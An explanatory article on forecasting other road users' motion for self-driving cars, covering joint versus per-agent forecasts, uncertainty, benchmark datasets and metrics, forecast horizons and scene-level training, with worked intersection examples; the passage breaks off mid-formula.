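# Forecasting the motion of all nearby vehicles in automated driving, and using the forecasts to assess collision risk

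## What a self-driving car forecasts, and in what form

In automated driving, motion forecasting (also called motion prediction or trajectory prediction) means estimating where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car cannot plan without these estimates, because traffic keeps moving while the car carries out its plan. Human drivers forecast all the time without noticing. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, gives the example of a driver nearing an intersection who allows for the possibility that the car in front may slow to yield, push through, or turn. An automated system has to represent such expectations as numbers, and the choice of numbers matters a great deal.

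A self-driving car, which engineers call the ego vehicle, approaches an intersection without traffic lights in a country that drives on the right. It comes from the south and is going straight on. Car A comes from the west and is also going straight on. Car B comes from the north and is signalling a left turn into the eastbound lane that A also needs, so only one of them can go first. The ego vehicle has to cross both cars' paths without knowing which will wait. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an automated vehicle has no direct access to other people's intentions. It has to infer them from how those people move, the surroundings and the traffic rules.

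### One driving cycle

The ego vehicle repeats the same series of steps several times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Perception software finds the objects in each scan, and a tracker matches them across scans to estimate their headings and speeds. For example, it identifies a car seen 40 metres away and then 37 metres away a moment later as the same car. The forecasting step uses these tracks and a map to predict future positions. The planner then compares candidate paths for the ego vehicle. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), it uses the forecasts to exclude paths that could end in a collision and selects a safe one from the rest. Control software turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The steps then start again with a new scan, so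 the car drives only the first stretch of any plan before a new one replaces it.

Errors early in this chain carry over into later steps. If the tracker briefly swaps the identities of A and B, the forecast for each car starts from the other's history. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) complain in their survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, that public benchmarks mostly hide this problem because they supply clean, curated tracks as input.

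Some newer systems train one large neural network to go from sensor data to a driving path. Yao observes that competitive systems of this kind typically keep forecasting as an explicit task. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, describes an example in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A component called World Decoder predicts the behaviour of other road users, generates paths for the car, and produces signals for checking those paths. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also shows forecasts for other road users as an output alongside the driving actions. Wang and colleagues argue that without explicit forecasts, engineers have trouble assessing why a network chose a path and whether it can handle rare cases.

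An *agent* is any other road user whose motion the system forecasts, so A and B are agents, and a cyclist behind them would be a third. The *horizon* is how far into the future a forecast reaches, in seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers about 83 metres in six seconds, which takes it well past most intersections. A *deterministic* forecast gives each agent one path with no measure of uncertainty, while a *probabilistic* forecast gives a probability distribution over future paths. A *mode* is one distinct outcome in that distribution, with its own probability, such as A going first with probability 0.6.

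### One distribution for the scene, or one per agent

The full object of interest is a joint forecast, which Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, define along these lines:

P(Y1, ..., YN | past, map)

Here Y1 is the whole future path of agent 1, YN is that of agent N, and the bar means "given what the car has observed so far and the map". A joint forecast gives the probability of each combination of paths. A *marginal* forecast covers one agent, whatever the others do: P(Y1 | past, map) for agent 1, P(Y2 | past, map) for agent 2, and so on. N marginal forecasts are easier to produce, and a planner that needs a forecast of the whole scene can multiply them. The result is correct only if the agents choose their paths independently, and they don't do so at an intersection.

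Suppose that over the next three seconds, car A goes while car B waits with probability 0.6, and B goes while A waits with probability 0.4. Separate forecasts would give the correct probability for each car, but multiplying them would give a probability of 0.24 that both cars go and 0.24 that neither does, although neither outcome can happen in this example.

| Next three seconds | Joint forecast | Product of the separate forecasts |
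|---|---|---|
| A enters, B waits | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B enters, A waits | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Both enter | 0 | 0.24 |
| Neither enters | 0 | 0.24 |

Almost half of the probability is now on outcomes that will not happen. The last row is the dangerous one for the ego vehicle because it gives a 24% chance that the intersection will be empty, when a car is certain to be in it. The row above overstates the risk by including a crash between A and B that neither driver would allow. According to Konstantinidis and colleagues, the likely results are needlessly hard braking, very conservative driving, or unsafe plans built on faulty assumptions.

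The ranking is also wrong, because both phantom outcomes now rank above "B enters, A waits", the second of the two outcomes that can really occur. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) lists this unreliable ordering among the faults of recombined forecasts, along with the number of combinations. Ten agents with six modes each have 6^10 combinations, or about 60 million.

If the ego vehicle has to cross only A's path, the marginal forecast is enough, because the chance that A enters is 0.6 in both columns. Marginal forecasts fall short when the safety of a plan depends on two or more agents at once. This remains true even if the network processes every car before forecasting each one. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) note in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that many models do this and still output an independent distribution for each agent.

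A joint forecast can also include a path for the ego vehicle itself, with modes such as "the ego vehicle proceeds, cross traffic yields". *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) tested whether removing this pairing of ego path and traffic changes a planner's decisions. The study used a joint model with six modes and, for the five learned ones, replaced the pairing with a product of the separate probabilities for the ego path and the traffic, as in the right-hand column above. The predicted paths and the separate probabilities stayed the same. On 1,400 recorded scenarios, the accuracy scores for individual agents did not change, but the planner's choice changed in 3.0% of cases, and in 8.1% under a setting that ties the traffic forecast more tightly to the path under consideration. The pairing therefore affects planners' choices in a way that per-agent scores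 do not measure. It is unclear whether the pairing improves those choices, because the measured differences in outcome slightly favoured the version without it and their confidence intervals included zero.

### Forms a distribution can take

The most common form is a short list of weighted paths. For example, vehicle A might go first along one path with probability 0.6, or wait at a given point with probability 0.4. In a joint forecast, each entry describes the whole scene, with one path per agent. The list is compact and a planner can check every entry, but each path is a line without width. If the ego vehicle's plan clears A's path by 30 centimetres, the list doesn't show that A might drift by half a metre.

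A forecast can express uncertainty as a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped spread around the expected position at each future instant. A single Gaussian per agent is not enough when the agent may do one of two different things. Suppose that in three seconds A will be either 20 metres beyond the stop line (probability 0.6) or waiting at it (0.4). The mean position is 12 metres beyond the line, where A will be in neither case. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for a car that may turn right or go straight, whose average path runs between the two. A Gaussian mixture avoids this by giving each possible outcome, or mode, its own probability and spread. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) applies the idea to whole scenes, giving each scene mode a set of agent paths and a weight. However, the designer of a mixture must fix the number of modes in advance, and the bell curves extend through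 kerbs and walls. Many models also treat the spread at each instant as independent of the last, so they do not capture the fact that a car running late after two seconds will probably still be late after three.

Forecasting with samples does not require the probability distribution to have a fixed shape. A generative model draws one or more random numbers and converts them into one complete future for all agents, and each new draw gives another future. Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that the number of draws can vary with the available computing time. Samples can miss rare events, however. An outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from six draws 94% of the time, and from a hundred draws 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that new random draws in every cycle can make the forecast path swing back and forth, which disrupts planning.

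Occupancy grids divide the road into cells instead of forecasting each agent separately. Each cell holds the probability that something will occupy it at a given moment. A grid can represent objects that fit no category, such as a load that has fallen off a truck, and probability distributions of any shape. But it doesn't record which object will occupy a cell. At the intersection, it could assign 0.6 to a cell in A's path and 0.4 to a cell in B's, without recording that exactly one of the two will be occupied. Some grids add a motion vector to each cell, which helps software work out which object is which. Fine grids that cover several seconds also need a lot of memory and computation.

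### Doubt about the driver and doubt about the model

The figure of 0.6 for car A can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. If A would go first in sixty of a hundred encounters that looked just like this one, the uncertainty comes from drivers' choices and is called aleatoric. If the training data included hardly any intersections of this shape, so that 0.6 is close to a guess, the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and is called epistemic. Wang and colleagues give the example of a construction site with a layout that was absent from the training data.

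One way to distinguish uncertainty about drivers' behavior from uncertainty due to limited training data is to train several copies of a model and compare their forecasts. If five copies all give A a probability near 0.6, the uncertainty is mostly about what the drivers will do. If they give 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is still 0.6, but the spread shows that the copies had too little training data for this situation. More data can resolve that disagreement, but it can't make the drivers predictable.

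Wang and colleagues split aleatoric uncertainty further into intention (which way the driver wants to go, or whether to yield) and motion (how exactly the driver carries it out). In a Gaussian mixture, the mode probabilities represent uncertainty about intention, and the spreads represent uncertainty about motion. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adds the aleatoric and epistemic covariances for positions, where a covariance extends variance to several dimensions. In one dimension, a standard deviation of 3 metres from driver behaviour (aleatoric) and one of 4 metres from uncertainty in the model itself (epistemic) give a total of 5 metres, because 9 + 16 = 25.

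The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Wang and colleagues count missing inputs as a source of epistemic uncertainty. So if a better camera could show that B's driver is looking the other way, some of the uncertainty that seemed to come from the driver's free choice was due to information the model lacked.

### Learning from recordings

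In forecasting, unlike in most machine-learning tasks, the recorded data already contain the correct answers. Researchers can cut a recording of traffic at any moment, give the model the first part and compare its output with the second. The two public collections used most in this research are *Argoverse 2*, from Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), and one from Ettinger and colleagues at Waymo.

| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo Open Motion Dataset |
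|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | 250,000 of 11 s | about 104,000 of 20 s, cut into windows of about 9 s |
| Total time | 763 hours | 574 hours |
| Past supplied | 5 s | 1 s |
| Future to forecast | 6 s | 8 s |
| Positions per second | 10 | 10 |
| Area | six US cities | six US cities |
| Agents to forecast | one focal agent, or several near the ego vehicle | up to eight, or one interacting pair |

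Argoverse 2 uses 80% of its scenes for training and splits the rest between validation and testing. Waymo's dataset includes pairs of interacting agents because Ettinger and colleagues believe merges and unprotected turns need joint forecasts. According to *MotionLM* (2023), a model must predict six weighted joint futures for each of these pairs, or six weighted paths for each agent it forecasts individually.

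Neither collection is a representative sample of driving, because both teams searched large archives for difficult scenes. Waymo's team used database queries to find, for example, two agents crossing paths within a certain time gap. Such scenes make good training material, since most driving is uneventful. But frequencies learned from them may not hold on ordinary streets, so the stated probabilities may be unreliable there.

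Each recording also shows only one future. If A went first, the recording doesn't show how often B would have gone first in the same situation, so a model can learn a probability such as the 0.6 only from many similar scenes. One training method adjusts the network so that its output distribution gives high probability to what really happened. Another, known as winner-takes-all, compares all K forecast futures with the recording and corrects only the path of the closest, leaving the other paths uncorrected. A separate term trains the network to give the closest future the highest probability. Konstantinidis and colleagues show an example in which one future forecast by a model trained this way has two cars suddenly driving backwards.

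### Measuring accuracy

The basic measure is *displacement error*, the distance in metres between the forecast and recorded positions. Papers either average it over the forecast horizon (ADE, average displacement error) or take it at the last instant (FDE, final displacement error). When a forecast has several paths, papers usually report a *best-of-K score*, which is the smallest error among the K paths, written minADE or minFDE. They often also report a miss rate, which in Argoverse 2 is the share of cases in which none of the K paths ends within 2 metres of the recorded end point.

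The scene-level version averages over the agents before it picks the best. For scene mode k, with N agents and T time steps,

error(k) = (1 / NT) × the sum, over all agents and time steps, of the distance between forecast and recorded position

and the score is the smallest error(k) among the K modes. The order of the two operations matters. Suppose A went first in the recording and B waited. Suppose also that a forecast is off by 1 metre on average for a car whose choice it got right, and by 12 metres for a car whose choice it got wrong. Model P offers two scenes, "A enters, B waits" and "B enters, A waits". Model Q offers "both enter" and "both wait". Agent by agent, both models contain a good path for A and a good path for B, so both score 1 metre. Scene by scene, P still scores 1 metre, while each of Q's scenes has one car right and one wrong and scores (1 + 12) / 2 = 6.5 metres.

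These distance scores don't account for the model's probabilities without an extra term. Brier-minFDE adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability the model assigned to its closest path, so a p of 0.6 adds 0.16. Waymo's benchmark mainly uses mean average precision, a measure from object detection that penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

Wilson and colleagues found that extending each vehicle's current velocity missed its position after six seconds by 17.4 metres on average, on scenes chosen for being hard. The winner of the 2022 Argoverse 2 competition missed by 4.61 metres when it could submit one path, and by 1.36 metres when it could submit six and only the closest counted. The smaller error reflects both the model's skill and the extra attempts. Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE, the average distance between a vehicle's actual path and the closest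 submitted path, keeps falling as a model is allowed to submit more paths, even if the probabilities it assigns them are poor.

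## How far ahead to forecast, and when a single path is not enough

### The horizon a car needs

A forecast must cover at least the time the ego vehicle needs to stop. If it is shorter, the car can commit to a stretch of road without a forecast of what will be there. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with half a second between detecting a hazard and starting to brake, the car travels 10 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 4 m/s², firm but well short of an emergency stop, takes another 20 / 4 = 5 seconds and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The total is 5.5 seconds and 60 metres.

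| Speed | Braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 4 m/s² | 3.0 s | 17.5 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 8 m/s² | 3.0 s | 35 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 4 m/s² | 5.5 s | 60 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2 m/s² | 10.5 s | 110 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 4 m/s² | 8.0 s | 127.5 m |

Motorway driving usually needs a shorter forecast than the last row suggests, because the car ahead is usually moving too. A car at 30 m/s closing on one at 20 m/s only has to slow by 10 m/s, which takes 3 seconds including the delay. Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate* that highway speeds call for forecasts of 2 to 5 seconds. That range suits flowing traffic, but a stationary queue still requires the full 8 seconds.

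Collisions late in a planned path often involve stationary cars. In *Hidden Hazards* (2026), a learned planner with undamaged camera images produced colliding plans in 16.1% of test scenes, mostly because it held its speed towards a car that the human driver had stopped behind. The median time to first contact was 4.5 seconds, and 96.3% of the collisions began after 3 seconds, so a collision check covering only the first three seconds would have passed nearly all of these plans. A real car would replan several times before contact, but at 20 m/s, each second it delays braking leaves it 20 metres less in which to stop.

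*Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2024) tested how the horizon affects driving. The team simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a car at 30, 40 or 50 km/h, gave the planner perfect forecasts, and varied the horizon from 0 to 20 seconds across 6,600 runs. A horizon of 1.6 seconds was enough to prevent every collision. At 50 km/h a car covers 22 metres in that time, and stopping within that distance takes about 4.3 m/s² of braking, more than twice the level the team class as highly uncomfortable.

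Longer horizons made the trips quicker and smoother. At 50 km/h, the pedestrian added 17.5% to the travel time with a horizon of 1.8 seconds but only 9.8% with 8 seconds. The share of comfortable braking peaked at a horizon of 10 seconds for the slowest car and 15 seconds for the other two. Braking from 50 km/h to a stop at 0.89 m/s², the team's limit for comfort, takes a similar time, nearly 16 seconds.

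Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues generally recommend forecasting 11.8 seconds ahead. That figure depends on giving comfort and travel time equal weight. For a food delivery vehicle with nobody on board, the same method gives 7.9 seconds. The 11.8-second figure also assumes perfect forecasts, and no real system can predict exactly where a pedestrian will be in twelve seconds. Long horizons also slowed the planner, and at 20 seconds it fell below ten updates a second and the braking became jerky.

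In practice, researchers tend to take the horizon from whatever dataset they use. The same paper lists fourteen popular datasets, with horizons between 3 and 8 seconds. By the calculation above, a vehicle braking at 4 m/s² can stop within 3 seconds only if it is travelling at 36 km/h or less.

### How the error grows

The simplest forecast assumes that every car keeps its present speed and direction. If a car accelerates or brakes, the forecast is off by ½ × acceleration × time². Even a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s² gives an error of 0.5 metres after one second, 4.5 metres after three and 18 metres after six. The position error caused by a mistake in the measured heading grows more slowly, in proportion to time. For a car at 20 m/s, a two-degree mistake puts the forecast off by 0.7 metres after one second and 4.2 metres after six, which is more than the width of a lane.

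Errors on recorded traffic are similar in size. *Probabilistic Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction with Lane Attention for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that a constant-velocity forecast on the first Argoverse collection missed by 5.09 metres after three seconds, as much as an unforeseen acceleration of 1.1 m/s² would produce. On paths that were not straight, the error rose to 7.60 metres. A simple recurrent network reduced these errors to 3.67 and 5.10 metres. The 17.4-metre error after six seconds on Argoverse 2 corresponds to an unforeseen acceleration of just under 1 m/s². Both collections favour difficult scenes, so errors in ordinary traffic should be smaller.

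Even for this baseline, published errors differ. Wilson and colleagues report 7.89 metres for constant velocity on the same older collection. Part of the difference probably comes from how each team estimated a car's current velocity from noisy positions.

More recent networks do much better, at least on motorways. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* reports errors second by second on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for city streets, using the nuScenes dataset.

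| Forecast | Paths scored | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, if the car accelerates at 1 m/s² | 1 | 0.50 m | 4.50 m | 12.50 m | 18.00 m |
| highD, deterministic network | 1 | 0.10 m | 0.71 m | 2.16 m | – |
| highD, average of several networks | 1 | 0.04 m | 0.51 m | 1.87 m | – |
| nuScenes, SAIL | not stated (the model outputs 25) | 0.12 m | 0.34 m | 0.65 m | 0.88 m |

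The highD rows are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight, while the nuScenes row is an average error. Learning makes the error much smaller, but the deterministic network's error still grows almost with the square of time, from 0.10 metres at one second to 2.16 metres at five. An unpredicted constant acceleration of about 0.17 m/s² would produce roughly the same errors.

Most of this error lies along the road, because drivers keep to their lanes. Wirthmüller and colleagues trained a model on more than 30,000 kilometres of highway driving, and its median sideways error at five seconds was below 0.21 metres. But a median is a poor measure of the error during lane changes, when sideways position matters most.

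Some models forecast one short step at a time and use each output as the input for the next, so small errors compound. In *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections*, Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) countered this by gradually replacing recorded positions with the model's own outputs during training. At a real intersection with traffic lights, their model's forecasts at 2, 5 and 10 seconds were more accurate than those that assumed constant velocity.

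The last row of the table shows smaller errors than the motorway results, even though city traffic is harder to forecast, probably because only the closest of several forecast paths was scored. When Rao and colleagues scored a single path from the same model on the same data, the error at six seconds was 6.45 metres. It fell to 2.42 metres with the closest of five paths and 1.99 metres with the closest of ten. Averages also hide the worst cases. In the hardest 1% of scenes, even the closest of five paths ended 17.2 metres from the car's true position.

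### When outcomes split

Forecast error grows smoothly only if the driver does roughly one thing, a little faster or slower than expected. Near a junction, the driver may do one of two quite different things. A deterministic model then tends to forecast an average that matches neither outcome, as a single Gaussian does, because of the way engineers train it.

Suppose that in a few seconds a car is equally likely to be stopped at the line or 30 metres beyond it. A network has to output one position, x metres beyond the line, and training commonly makes the squared error as small as possible. The average squared error is

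0.5 × x² + 0.5 × (30 − x)²

The average squared error is smallest at x = 15, where it equals 225. Choosing either of the real outcomes gives 450, twice as much, so training pushes the network towards 15 metres. A planner that relies on this forecast keeps clear of an empty patch of road and may drive through one of the two places where the car could be. More data or a larger network will not help, because 15 metres is the forecast that minimises the error used in training.

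Training on plain distance instead of squared distance changes the forecast. If the car goes on with probability 0.6, a forecast of 18 metres minimises the average squared error, but a forecast of 30 metres minimises the average distance error. The car might actually be at 30 metres, but this forecast is 30 metres wrong in four cases out of ten and gives the planner no indication of that risk.

Oh and Peng (2019), in *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles*, describe two cases from an intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which the expected path turned out to be wrong. In the first, a car was waiting at a red light and could reasonably be forecast to stay there, but the light turned green 0.35 seconds later and the car drove off. In the second, a driver approached a yellow light at speed. The single most likely path had the car stopping, but the driver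 went through after the light had turned red. A probabilistic version of the model with two modes included both stopping and crossing.

Only the yellow-light case needed a probabilistic forecast. When Oh and Peng also gave their model the future timing of the lights, sent by radio from the intersection, much of the uncertainty disappeared. In 15-second sequences that ran from green through yellow to red, the average final error was 0.7 metres with the timing and 14.7 metres without it, although there were only 32 such sequences. This suggests looking for information that could reduce the uncertainty before modelling it as chance. However, signal timing does not determine what a driver will do at a yellow light, and few intersections broadcast it.

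### Are probabilistic forecasters more accurate?

Papers often report much smaller displacement errors for probabilistic methods than for deterministic ones. Tang and Ma (2025), in *INTENT*, point out that probabilistic methods are usually scored on the best of K forecasts, with K about 20, and doubt that this comparison is appropriate. Their doubt is reasonable, because counting only the smallest of 20 errors can lower a method's score even if its individual forecasts are no more accurate.

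Suppose the car is equally likely to stop at the line or continue 30 metres beyond it. A deterministic forecast of 15 metres beyond the line is always wrong by 15 metres. A probabilistic forecast that includes both paths has a best-of-two error of zero. If only its top-ranked path counts, it is right half the time and wrong by 30 metres the other half, so its average error is also 15 metres. Neither method predicts whether the driver will stop, so the zero error comes entirely from allowing a second guess.

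Extra guesses reduce the error of the closest guess even when the forecast involves no skill. If a car is equally likely to end up anywhere in the next 30 metres, one guess in the middle misses by 7.5 metres on average. With six evenly spaced guesses, the closest misses by an average of 1.25 metres.

The highD experiments in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* allow a fairer comparison, because the deterministic and probabilistic versions share a design. Averaged over five seconds, the deterministic version's error was 0.56 metres. One probabilistic version ran a single network many times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Its error was 0.54 metres for the mean path and 0.20 metres for the closest of 80 paths. The other combined several separately trained networks (a deep ensemble), and its errors were 0.44 metres for the mean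 path and 0.15 metres for the closest of 80.

On equal terms, the gain was 4% for one method and 21% for the other. At the final instant, the dropout version was slightly worse than the deterministic one, with an error of 1.79 metres compared with 1.76. Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from averaging several networks, which a deterministic system could also do.

Best-of-K scores also influence which models researchers build, because they favor models that overstate the probability of rare outcomes. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied the case where a model draws K random futures and only the closest counts. They showed that for large K, the best-scoring distribution is approximately the square root of the true one, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a car ends up in one area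 90% of the time and in another of the same size 10% of the time, with positions spread evenly within each. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are about 0.95 and 0.32, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The best-scoring model therefore gives the rare outcome a probability of about 25%, two and a half times the true value.

This happens because hundreds of guesses already cover the common area densely, so one more there gains almost nothing, while one in the rare area occasionally prevents a large miss. For a bell-shaped distribution, taking the square root makes the spread about 41% wider, which distorts any collision probability a planner computes from it. Thiede and Brahma checked the result numerically with 256 draws per case and found the minimum at the point derived in the proof. With one draw, the model tends to learn the mean instead, so the same score can favour too little spread or too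 much, depending on N.

Leaderboards usually allow six paths, and the scores depend heavily on which six are chosen. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) explains that a distance score rewards clustering the paths around the likeliest outcome, while Waymo's precision score rewards spreading them out, because extra paths that end close to the first correct one earn nothing. When the team selected six paths from one trained model to minimise distance, the final error was 1.03 metres and the precision score was 0.16. Selecting for coverage instead gave 1.33 metres and 0.50. A reader who saw only one pair of scores could judge the model excellent or poor.

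The way paths are selected from a model's forecast can change which version ranks best. Knoche and colleagues compared a version trained only on its closest path with one trained on the probability it gave to what really happened. On their raw outputs, the closest-path version had the smaller final error, 1.05 metres against 1.22. When the team instead chose each version's six paths to minimise the error expected under its own distribution, the closest-path version had the larger error, 1.08 metres against 1.02. This kind of selection can work well only if the distribution is realistic. In one variant of another model, QCNet, it raised the error from 1.34 to 2.96 metres, which the team attribute to a poor fit on curves, where the model aligned its uncertainty with the car's previous heading.

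A simple correction is to score only the most likely path. Yao notes that papers commonly report results for both one path and six, and that if a model outputs more, the evaluation keeps those with the highest predicted probabilities. The single-path score evaluates every method on the same number of paths, but it can reward forecasting a position the car will not occupy. If a car is equally likely to end up at either of two positions 30 metres apart, forecasting the midpoint gives a root-mean-square error of 15 metres, while forecasting either of the two positions gives 21.

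The probabilistic miss rate described by Wang and colleagues, like Brier-minFDE, penalises a forecast for assigning a low probability to the closest path. A hit with p = 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.4, and a complete miss receives 1. Such penalties discourage padding the list with unlikely guesses, but they are still based on only one path.

Researchers judge the whole distribution with the *negative log-likelihood*, which Abdel Madjid and colleagues list among the standard measures. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. Suppose again that the car stops half the time. A model that gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 in every case. A model that gives stopping 0.99 scores 0.01 when the car stops and 4.61 when it goes on, an average of 2.31. Both models have a perfect best-of-two score, but the overconfident one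 has a worse average negative log-likelihood.

Because positions are continuous, log-likelihood can only score a forecast that gives a probability density. A single path with no spread around it has no density, and many generative models produce only samples. Thiede and Brahma suggest estimating a density from the samples at each instant and reporting the resulting log-likelihood alongside the closest-of-N error, because scoring each instant separately does not measure whether a path is consistent over time.

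The two kinds of score can also disagree about which forecaster is better. On highD, the ensemble had the smaller distance error, but the dropout version had the better log-likelihood, 0.47 against 0.51. Anyone who claims that probabilistic forecasts are more accurate should therefore specify the score. A probabilistic forecast reliably adds a second possible outcome and an estimate of its probability, which can be useful even when its best single path is no closer to the vehicle's actual path.

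### When one path is enough

Deterministic forecasts have three advantages. The same input always gives the same output, an engineer can easily see what the system predicted, and a planner has only one path per car to avoid. Tang and Ma consider deterministic results more stable and cite a deterministic model that led a pedestrian forecasting benchmark.

Speed was once also a strong reason to forecast only a single path. The method of Oh and Peng took less than 10 milliseconds to forecast a single path on a laptop, but 5 to 10 seconds to build a distribution from 1,000 samples. That gap has largely closed, at least for models that produce several paths in one pass. The SAIL model takes 18 milliseconds to forecast twelve road users on one graphics card.

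Allowing for uncertainty can also make driving worse. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) compared truck planners that did and did not allow for uncertainty in simulated highway traffic. Allowing for it reduced or eliminated collisions where the deterministic version had them, but when that version was already collision-free, the wider safety distances sometimes only raised the cost of the drive. Allowing for uncertainty also did not make up for too short a horizon. A planner that looked one step ahead had a collision rate of 86% even with uncertainty included, while the same type of planner with four steps had no collisions.

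One path per car is enough when its plausible error stays smaller than the clearance in the plan, and when the ego vehicle would do the same thing whatever the other driver decides. By the error formula, an unforeseen acceleration uses up the clearance in √(2 × clearance / acceleration). If the clearance is 2 metres, an unforeseen 1 m/s² uses it up in 2 seconds, and an emergency stop at 8 m/s² does so in 0.7 seconds. A single path with a safety margin works well when the ego vehicle is 40 metres behind a car on a motorway, because even the emergency stop takes 3.2 seconds to use up that clearance, and the ego vehicle will have started braking long before then.

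A single predicted path is not enough at the intersection with cars A and B. The ego vehicle needs several seconds of warning, and what it should do depends on whether A waits or goes. It therefore needs a joint forecast that includes both outcomes and their probabilities.

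## Forecasting all vehicles together

A joint forecast for the intersection has to contain at least two futures, "A enters, B waits" and "B enters, A waits". Most current forecasters begin by turning the map and each agent's recent movement into lists of numbers, then mixing information between the lists. After that, they differ mainly in which of the agents' choices they treat as independent.

### Encoding the scene

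The model in Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses each agent's size and its recent positions, headings and velocities, along with the road lines and the recent state of the traffic lights. These inputs don't include indicator lights, so the model would have to infer car B's left turn from the car's position and movement.

A small network turns each agent's history, and each piece of lane, into a *token*, which is a list of numbers (128 of them in the models that Konstantinidis and colleagues built). The tokens then exchange information through a mechanism called attention. To update A's token, the network computes a score for each token in the scene, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the tokens in those proportions:

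weight of token j = exp(score j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

If only three tokens mattered, with scores of 2 for car B, 1 for the lane ahead and 0 for a parked van, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network adds the weighted mixture to A's token, so most of the new information comes from B. Training determines how the network computes the scores. Konstantinidis and colleagues repeat this process for four rounds, so information can also reach A indirectly, for example from a pedestrian through B.

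Baniodeh and colleagues measure every position relative to the ego vehicle. The alternative is to describe each agent and lane piece in its own coordinates and store the relation between each pair separately. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) does this with five numbers per pair: the sine and cosine of the difference in heading, the sine and cosine of the direction from one to the other, and the distance. The numbers for a car nearing a stop line are then the same whether the road runs north or east, so the network doesn't have to learn the two cases separately. Wang's team consider a single shared frame simpler but say it often generalises less well.

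At this stage, attention covers only the agents' past behavior. B's approach can lower the probability that A enters, but only the second stage can link A entering to B waiting.

### Multiplying separate forecasts

The simplest method needs no new training. Konstantinidis and colleagues took a model that predicts six paths for each agent, each with a probability. They scored a combination of paths, one per agent, by multiplying the paths' probabilities, and kept the six best combinations. To avoid listing millions of combinations, their program adds one agent at a time and keeps only the most probable partial combinations.

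Multiplying the cars' path probabilities treats their choices as independent, which already puts the outcomes for A and B in the wrong order. With more cars, the list can also omit an outcome that could happen. Suppose that the scene has ten cars, including A and B, and that each has one path with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4. The top combination gives every car its likelier path, so A enters and B waits. The next ten combinations each switch a single car and are two-thirds as probable. "B enters, A waits" needs two switches, so it is only four-ninths as probable as the top combination and ranks below all ten. A list of six therefore omits it. The other five combinations on that list each switch one car, and any that switches A or B can't happen.

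### Training on whole scenes

A forecaster can instead learn to output complete scenes. The network still produces K paths per agent, but every agent's first path belongs to scene 1, every agent's second path to scene 2, and so on. Training then applies the winner-takes-all rule to whole scenes. It averages the error over all agents in each scene and corrects only the scene with the lowest average. If A went first in the recording, the paths of A and B in that scene both move towards what happened. Because the paths in a scene are corrected together, the method does not assume that agents move independently.

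The weakness is that training corrects the predicted paths only in the scene that came closest to the recording. Suppose that for one recording, scene 1 is off by 0.8 metres, scene 2 by 9 metres, and scene 3, in which both cars suddenly reverse, by 14 metres. The training error is the smallest of these, 0.8 metres. It would still be 0.8 metres if scene 3 were replaced by a plausible scene that was off by 7 metres. Training therefore doesn't favour plausible alternatives over absurd ones, and a scene slot that rarely comes closest gets hardly any correction. The separate confidence term may lower the probability of scene 3, but it doesn't change the cars' paths.

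Correcting all K scenes towards every recording would be worse. Every slot would drift towards the same average, as a deterministic forecast does.

A compromise is to train on the probability that the whole forecast gave to the recorded scene, as *Beyond Waypoint Regression* does. The quantity to minimise is

−log (p1 × f1 + p2 × f2 + ... + pK × fK)

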